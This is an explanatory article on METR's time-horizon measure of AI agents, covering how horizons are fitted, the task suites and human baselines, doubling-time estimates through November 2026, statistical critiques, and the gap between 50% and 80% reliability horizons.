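# Whether the growth in AI agents' task time horizons extends to messy, open-ended machine learning research

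## What a time horizon measures

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every few months on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Few tasks in machine learning research are like this, so the same growth may or may not appear there.

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems' capabilities and how dangerous they might be, built the measure behind that finding. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) named it the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. They wanted a measure that would stay useful for longer than the usual benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which models score close to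 zero at first and close to the maximum a few years later, when their scores no longer show which model is more capable. Rein, who helped write the paper, said in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP) that the aim was a single vertical axis on which models many years apart could all be plotted. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

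### From timed tasks to a curve

A language model only produces text, so to turn it into an agent, METR puts it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the state of the computer, reasons in writing, and issues a command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. In the original study, the simplest scaffold ran the single command the model produced. A more complex one had the model propose six commands and score each, then ran the best. These choices can change performance a good deal, so a time horizon strictly describes a model together with its scaffold.

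Skilled professionals first make timed attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agent will get. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. One very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average.) The agent then attempts every task several times, eight in the original study and six in METR's current practice, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. If the program gives a numerical score instead, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

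The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length for each agent:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of h and β are chosen so that the curve matches the agent's record as closely as possible. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the agent's chance of success is σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

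If the formula uses natural logarithms, the odds of success against failure are (h/t)^β. When β is 1, an agent succeeds twice as often as it fails on tasks half as long as its horizon, and fails twice as often as it succeeds on tasks twice as long as its horizon. A smaller β flattens the curve, so the agent succeeds on some tasks and fails on others over a wider range of task lengths. The same curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate, such as the 80% horizon, which is considerably shorter.

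For example, the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, starts near a 100% chance of success for tasks of a few seconds and falls as tasks get longer. It crosses 50% at about 12 hours, which is the model's horizon. Because the horizon comes from the whole curve and not from a count of successes on 12-hour tasks, results on much shorter tasks can change it. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) refitted the curve after replacing all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this only improved the model's record, the horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without those few failures on easy tasks.

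Putting task length on a logarithmic scale also builds in the assumption that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step for an agent as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a curve that was free to bend. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so the first step is much easier than the second. Elsewhere the curve was close to a straight line. The assumption therefore distorts comparisons among models from a few years ago, whose horizons lay in that range of 2 to 30 minutes, more than comparisons among models whose horizons run to hours.

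### The tasks

The original 170 tasks came from three collections. METR wrote the first, Software Atomic Actions, to cover single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One of its 66 tasks is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could already manage questions like that. The second collection, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, ranging from a minute to 30 hours long. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent gets examples of data in two formats and has to work out the conversion rules and write a script that applies them.

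RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) comes closest to machine learning research, but it supplied only seven tasks, each rated at eight hours. In one task, a neural network's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words) have been scrambled, and the job is to restore as much of the network's performance as possible. A program then measures how well the repaired network predicts text from the web. For these tasks, unlike the others, METR gave people a fixed eight hours and told them to get the best result they could. An agent passes if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

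METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks: the same 66 short actions, 157 tasks from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks most resemble research, but they make up only about 2% of the suite, and even they give the agent a stated goal and a numerical score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks differ from real work in that they are all scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and seldom penalize a single mistake. They grouped such differences under the term "messiness".

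### Whose hours

The human time for a task depends heavily on who does it. Writing a script to process a small table of data might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone junior 15 to 30 minutes, Rein said in the interview. METR's baseliners, the people whose times set the task lengths, are mostly contractors. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and paid them bonuses for success and for speed. For tasks that take only a few seconds, it used its own staff and a purpose-built timer. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

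About half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed or had to be thrown out, and METR excluded them when calculating task lengths. A failure can mean that a task is hard, but Rein said people also failed because they had never used a particular tool, got bored, or gave up early to move on to a task more likely to earn them a bonus. Excluding failures biases the lengths of hard tasks downward, because the people who would have needed the longest are left out of the average. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same calculation to the human baseliners as to the models, they found a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though the baseliners were paid for up to eight hours a task. They consider that figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, which seems right, but it means that a two-hour horizon doesn't show whether an agent does better or worse than a person given two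 hours.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in the current suite have no usable measurement of how long a human takes, so they rely on an expert's estimate instead. In its March note, METR compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. It judged that four out of five estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and four out of five single human attempts within a factor of about three.

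Because the measure counts only people who can do a task, it also leaves out most of the expertise the task requires. Daniel Filan, Rein's interviewer, objected that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may need no longer for it than for multiplying two two-digit numbers, though the equation is surely harder in some sense. Rein agreed and said the omission was deliberate. Many benchmarks already test rare knowledge, and models do very well on some of them while still failing at everyday errands. He hoped task length would come closer to measuring how many actions a job requires, though he called that idea mushy. If the hard part of a research project is knowing which experiment to run, the measure captures that difficulty only to the extent that it slows people down.

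Even more important, the baseliners were new to each task. Kwa and colleagues tested how much difference this makes with five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, which the repository's maintainers had already resolved. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One contractor took 81 minutes to fix a missing-file error that a maintainer had fixed in 5. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR had contractor times for only four of the five issues, so the ratio is rough. Taken at face value, a one-hour time horizon would correspond to roughly 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who already knows the code.

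The contractors and the agents also got stuck in different places. The contractors tended not to know the tools, whereas the agents knew them but got lost in the wider codebase. In about 30 runs, no agent managed to add simple comments across ten files, a chore that took a maintainer less than five minutes. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR now recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and few researchers in the middle of a project are in that position.

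### What the hours do not mean

In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) described a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The hours are the time a human would need, though people often take them for the length of time an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. A reader can't tell from a 12-hour horizon whether an agent ran for 40 minutes or for two days.

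The word "serial" matters because solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems does not lengthen an agent's horizon. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of the agent, could split that work and finish in an hour. The long tasks METR has in mind are hard to split up this way. Its example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Much research is like this, but not all of it. A sweep over two hundred settings of a training run may take a month and still be a short task repeated many times.

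### Level and growth rate

If agents do worse at research than at METR's tasks, the effect on forecasts depends on whether the gap is in level or in growth rate. A gap in level means that time horizons on research are shorter by a fixed factor but double just as often. A gap in growth rate means that they take longer to double.

If a time horizon is currently h₀ and doubles every D days, it will reach a milestone M in D × log₂(M/h₀) days, where log₂(M/h₀) is the number of doublings needed. If the current horizon were k times shorter, it would reach every milestone D × log₂(k) days later, whether the milestone is a week of human work or a decade. If the horizon started at h₀ but took longer to double, D′ days instead of D, the delay would be (D′ − D) × log₂(M/h₀) days, which is greater for longer milestones.

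Kwa and colleagues worked through an example using o1, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours, would take about eight doublings, which is 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, agents would need one more doubling and would reach that milestone 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later. For a milestone of a year of work, roughly 2,000 hours, the halved horizon would still add a delay of 0.6 years, while the slower doubling would add nearly seven years.

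By this arithmetic, even large differences in level amount to fairly short delays. The worst case from METR's repository, a factor of 18 between outsiders and maintainers, is a little over four doublings, or two and a half years at o1's rate, and less if horizons double faster. METR has also found large gaps in level between fields, though it reports similar exponential growth across the fields it has compared. By the January note's figures, horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which puts visual computer use five to seven doublings behind.

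Agents that score badly on research-like tasks today might be a fixed number of doublings behind, or they might be falling further behind every year. A comparison at a single date cannot show which is true. Finding out requires measuring several generations of models on both kinds of task.

Some measurement errors change the horizons but barely affect their growth rate. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, for example, every model's horizon goes up together, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend more than any one point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, but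 doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis lacked the data to test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and that could change the doubling time too.

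## How fast horizons have grown and how firm the trend is

When Kwa and colleagues published their first results in March 2025, the best model they had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. Six years earlier, GPT-2 could do only tasks that take a person a few seconds. Over those six years, the longest measured horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted this history much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have horizons reaching infinity on a particular date.

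Growth has been faster since the paper came out. In its January 2026 note, METR estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after publication, or one doubling every three and a half months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had already reported a speed-up in August 2025, with estimated doubling times of around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

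In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its task suite that has more long tasks and leaves out some flawed ones. On the new suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the release, focuses on the increase in estimated growth, from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. At least part of that increase seems to have come from the new tasks and not from new models, so the choice of tasks can affect the doubling time as well as the horizons. A few weeks later METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

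The latest figures come from the post that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Their new suite, TH2, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and a few tests of judgement on which the models did poorly. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

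| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 alone | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Since 2023, on Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Press accounts of the update, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), misreported the original chart's doubling time as four months. It was seven months, and four is closer to the rate since 2023.

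A forecast made before these results helps show whether growth has really sped up. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that growth at the 2019 to 2025 rate would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours to allow for faster growth, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The models reached 40 hours, a working week, a month before the end of the year, which is twice the year-end horizon the old trend implied.

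### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if its task suite has enough tasks that the model fails, and by the spring of 2026 it was running out of them. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, so for a model that succeeds half the time at 12 hours, there is little data to show where its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR computes its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve of success rate against task length each time. Cotra reported that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from the lower bound to the upper bound would take more than a year.

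On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last new point on its old chart, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's November release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

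The data were thin long before then. Through most of 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length, as the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, for example, was just under an hour, which looks too low given that it succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. But it failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking, in which case the low horizon had little to do with the length of the tasks.

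Kwa, replying to another critic, explained that METR had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create. That was sensible for a paper estimating growth across several orders of magnitude, but it left little data for comparing each new model with the last, as readers began to do. METR advised against such comparisons in the January note. Its author couldn't tell whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

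The early end of the trend has a similar weakness, because the horizons of GPT-2 and its immediate successors depend almost entirely on the suite's shortest tasks. METR acknowledged that these tasks are of lower quality than some existing benchmarks, but argued that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A rough calculation using only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports this. The doubling time is about seven months if GPT-2's horizon was three seconds and five and a half if it was half a second. A sixfold error in GPT-2's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about a fifth, and it would have less effect on a line fitted to all the models.

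### Estimated human times

METR's task lengths are also least certain for long tasks, most of which have only an estimate and no human baseline. If these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025, a point it credits to Tom Cunningham, a member of its staff. Some of the estimates are wrong. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025), who wrote one of the HCAST tasks, reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of that task and 10 hours for the hard one.

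Overrating the length of the longest tasks would distort an estimate of recent growth far more than an estimate of the long-run trend. The original suite covers a range of about 10,000 to 1, or roughly thirteen doublings. If METR had rated its longest tasks at twice their true length and its shortest ones correctly, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the long-run doubling time would be about 8% too short. But the rise from one hour to 12, which took about a year, is only three and a half doublings, and removing one would lengthen the doubling time for that year by 40%.

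TH2 probably makes this problem worse. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal, and the longer a task is, the fewer people anyone can pay to do it from start to finish. The 3.6-month figure therefore depends heavily on how well experts can estimate the time people need for tasks that take about a week.

Random error in the time estimates can also inflate horizons. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose times are too high, so a model that passes them gets credit for more hours than the work takes. Alexander Barry, who tested the statistical model in the March 2026 note for METR, tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%. Barry also added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back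 to zero noise, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry stressed how uncertain this second result is, and could not rule out a reduction of anywhere between nothing and 60%.

These corrections barely change the horizons of models older than Opus 4.5, so they would flatten the recent part of the trend rather than just shift the whole trend. In ErnestScribbler's more reassuring reanalysis, horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times hardly changed. Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But the one bias the reanalysis could not test grows with task length, and that kind of bias is the most likely to change the doubling time.

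### Other curves and other tasks

On 3 March 2026, before Barry's note, METR corrected its calculation by removing a penalty on steep curves, which had made every model's curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then replaced the logistic curve with about ten alternatives, some with a built-in failure rate on trivial tasks and some with no fixed shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, while often raising their 80% horizons. METR's own formula, changed to use a single slope for all models, best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it.

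Changing the tasks had a larger effect than any of these curves. About 15% of the suite is public, and Barry recalculated the horizons without those tasks in case models had seen them in training. Most horizons moved by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the machine learning research tasks in RE-Bench, which are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorized them.

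Barry suspected noise from the small number of tasks rather than cheating. Still, a striking amount of the record horizon comes from the tasks closest to research. Those tasks all involve getting the best possible score on some measure, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so they don't show how well it would do at research that has no such measure.

With both the noise correction and the removal of public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about a year older, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The published figures for these two models imply a doubling every 3.3 months, while the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every five months. This comparison is only a rough guide because it relies on just two models and mixes two versions of the suite. But even Barry's lowest estimates leave recent growth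 faster than one doubling every seven months.

*How to game the METR plot* raised the more basic doubt that the exponential trend may be a product of the method. According to a commenter on the post, o3 scored 66% overall on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%. The fitted curve turns this modest rise into a threefold increase in time horizon. The post's author reproduced the exponential trend from overall scores alone, without any record of which tasks each model had passed.

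A METR employee replied that many other curves give the same result. The exponential appears because the tasks are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of length and the models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. Another reader had estimated horizons using only tasks close to the 50% point and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The author came to think that the choice of curve doesn't matter. Still, "twice the horizon" means only that the tasks take humans twice as long, which doesn't imply that the model is twice as good an engineer.

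The doublings are not equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-4, from early 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so the first three doublings after it fall in that easy range. An estimate that starts in 2023 counts them the same as the later, harder ones.

Growth did not slow once models had passed 30 minutes, as it should have if those early doublings had inflated the trend. The horizon rose from 59 minutes in March 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, a little over five doublings in twenty months, or one every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential itself. Neither their calculation nor METR's uses release dates, so the method does not force the points to line up over time. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours, and the rescaled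 results almost matched METR's horizons. The chart seems to track a real ability on these tasks, even where the figures in hours are misleading.

The shape of the growth is less certain. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that several growth paths fit the record about equally well, and its author thought the true uncertainty was even larger because the analysis treats human task times as exactly known. The measured growth rate also depends on using a fixed success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human baseliners. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

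Under that definition, the horizon is the point where two falling curves cross, one for the model and one for people. When the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves that point a long way, which would explain much of the difference. The human curve is also lower than it should be, since baseliners often gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The 1.9-month figure therefore seems too unreliable to base conclusions on.

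### Training on similar tasks

AI companies train their models on work much like METR's tasks. METR has published a description of every HCAST task, and those that take a few hours are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine learning engineering. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company that wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate similar exercises, though it does not accuse anyone of doing this for the sake of METR's chart. Companies also have commercial reasons to improve these skills, and OpenAI has said that it targets them in its Codex coding models. Whatever the motive, such training would make horizons grow fastest on the tasks METR measures.

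This objection has become stronger as training methods have changed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Any task with an automatic score can be used this way. METR conceded in January that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, its tasks would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, which is hard to achieve. METR also mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work where progress is quickest.

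Most models' horizons hardly changed in Barry's test on private tasks, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for those models. The test is still not conclusive, because a model can get better at hacking contests in general without having seen the ones METR uses.

A reply to *How to game the METR plot* agreed that current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argued that exponential growth is much better supported than any single measurement, because the evidence for it includes six years of data and similar trends in other collections of tasks. In its January note, METR likewise gave more weight to the slope of the long-run trend than to any single model's horizon.

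A critical article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the other collections are unpersuasive. Many also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and companies train for all of them, so they could easily share the same error.

Reinforcement learning can't explain the seven-month trend, which took shape mostly before companies used it much. It may explain the faster growth since 2024, which came just as companies were scaling up this training. If so, the extra speed may be confined to work that a program can check, and horizons on other work would grow more slowly. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. As of November 2026, the measured doubling time showed no sign of a slowdown.

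### Figures for an extrapolation

For tasks like METR's, a forecast can start from a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, as long as it allows for an error of at least a factor of two in either direction. Choosing a doubling time is harder. The recent estimates are close together, at 3.6 to 4.5 months, but they draw on many of the same models and the same kind of checkable task, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The seven-month estimate is based on the longest record but has already proved too slow for this sort of work. It is still useful as the slow case, because the causes of the recent speed-up may not last or apply to other kinds of work.

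If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it would grow from 40 hours to a month of human work (167 hours) in about eight months, and to a year of work (2,000 hours) in just under two years. If it doubles every seven months, reaching the same lengths would take 14 months and a little over three years. If the 40-hour starting figure is too high by a factor of 2.3, each date arrives about five months later at the faster rate and eight months later at the slower one.

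## The gap between 50 and 80 percent reliability

These dates are for tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. A researcher who hands over day-long tasks and gets nothing usable back from half of them may well decide it is quicker to work alone. METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed in four of five attempts. This is several times shorter than the 50% horizon. For a forecast, it matters more whether the 80% horizon is growing as fast as the 50% horizon, and the evidence is mixed.

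### From the slope to the 80% horizon

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The logistic function σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or ln 4. Setting β(ln h − ln t) equal to ln 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Dividing the 50% horizon h by the 80% horizon gives 4^(1/β), which depends only on β, the steepness of the curve. Because 4 is 2², the 80% horizon is 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon. When β is 1, the gap is two doublings, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

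For models released up to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.77 and 1. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. On that evidence, the ratio between the two horizons was steady, and the 80% horizon reached any given length a year or so after the 50% horizon did.

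Later models have shallower curves. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. In a comment on *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Kwa gave 42 minutes as METR's 80% horizon for what he took to be the same model. The ratio is about 7, so β is ln 4/ln 7, or 0.71. For Opus 4.6, the figures in METR's March note work out to a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which gives a ratio of about 10 and a β of 0.59. The table adds three earlier models. Its figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, which tdo (2025) listed in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out.

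| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.01 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | 42 min | about 7 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 70 min | about 10 | 0.59 |

In the roughly one year between the first model and the last, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, which would mean doubling times of 3.3 and 5.4 months respectively. If that is right, the 80% horizon is now growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, so reliable performance is falling further behind.

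### Whether the gap is really widening

Some of the rise in the table's ratios comes from the change of task suite. The first three models' figures are from the original suite and the two Opus models' are from the enlarged one, on which much older models also have high ratios. In METR's February 2026 figures for the enlarged suite, GPT-4 has a 50 percent horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 37 seconds, a ratio of roughly 6.5. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, has horizons of about 4 minutes at 50 percent and 29 seconds at 80 percent, a ratio of roughly 8. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may explain these high ratios, because a model whose success rate barely changes over that range will get a shallow curve.

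The ratio also depends on how METR calculates it. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50 percent reliability and 63 minutes for 80 percent, a ratio of 14. When it removed the penalty on steep curves in March, the ratio fell to 10, though the model's results had not changed. The same correction would also narrow the ratios of the earlier models in the table, so it doesn't explain away the widening.

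A deeper problem is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on tasks of one length change the predicted success rate at quite different lengths. METR warned in its January note that a model could improve on tasks it rarely completes and end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve. The curve is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time at 70 minutes and 50% of the time at 12 hours, the formula predicts a 20% success rate at about 120 hours. The longest task in the suite is only a quarter of that length, so there are no data at that end of the curve.

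Failures on trivial tasks also have a surprisingly large effect on the fitted curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If a model succeeds 90% of the time where the curve predicts 99.9%, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which lowers the predicted success rate on hour-long tasks. When Barry turned every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from about 10 to about 4. The failures on easy tasks are real and matter to anyone who needs an agent to do simple chores reliably, but they are poor evidence of how often it completes an hour's work.

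Some of the other curves Barry tried raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%, while others made little difference. For Opus 4.6, capping the success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on any task, gives an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes. A local regression, which has no fixed shape, gives about 67 minutes. So the 70-minute figure isn't just a result of using the logistic formula.

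The most interesting alternative gives every model the same slope, which forces the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons to be the same for every model and so rules out widening by assumption. For Opus 4.6, it yields horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes and 96 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. This version predicted best in Barry's tests, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result using 12 measures of accuracy on held-out tasks. The shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of them, including all three that concentrate on success rates near 80%. If the slopes really differed as much as the table suggests, sharing one slope should have made the predictions less accurate. The differences in slope between models seem to contain more noise than information, though smaller real differences could still exist.

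Errors in the recorded human completion times also flatten the curve. If a task that METR lists at 30 minutes really takes a person three hours, a model's failures on it lower the model's apparent success rate at 30 minutes. Barry's extrapolation to error-free task times raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes, and cut its 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. This reduces the ratio between the two horizons to 6. Combining this correction with the shared slope, the ceiling or a survival curve gives ratios between 5 and 5.5.

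These ratios are back in the range of the original paper. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the noise correction also raises older models' 80% horizons and would narrow their ratios too, so the ratios could still have widened somewhat over time. Leaving out the public tasks, by contrast, lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes and its 80% horizon to about 51 minutes, a ratio of more than 8.

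### Two meanings of 80 percent

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, raised a different objection, that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The post distinguishes two kinds of horizon because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a task picked at random, whose difficulty is unknown.

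The typical and marginal horizons are equal at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the marginal horizon is much shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. An easy task's success rate can be at most 20 points above 80%, while a hard task's can be as much as 80 points below. For the most recent model in the first version of the analysis, the typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes.

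The marginal horizon matters most to someone deciding whether to delegate a job. Kwa replied that METR's method already comes close to measuring it, because METR fits the curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including hard ones. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR had computed the typical horizon, but wasn't convinced that METR had computed the marginal one either.

Barry had built a similar statistical model, also to estimate the marginal horizon, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the reanalysis got much shorter ones. Barry guessed that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. That seems plausible, since by Barry's rough count people had actually completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

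So for one model and nearly the same data, the 80% horizon might be anywhere from 5 minutes to almost two hours. Most of that spread is a disagreement about the horizon's level. Under steady exponential growth, the reanalysis projects that the typical 80% horizon will reach a month of work in February 2029 and the marginal one in October 2030. The gap is also 20 months for a milestone of 125 years of work.

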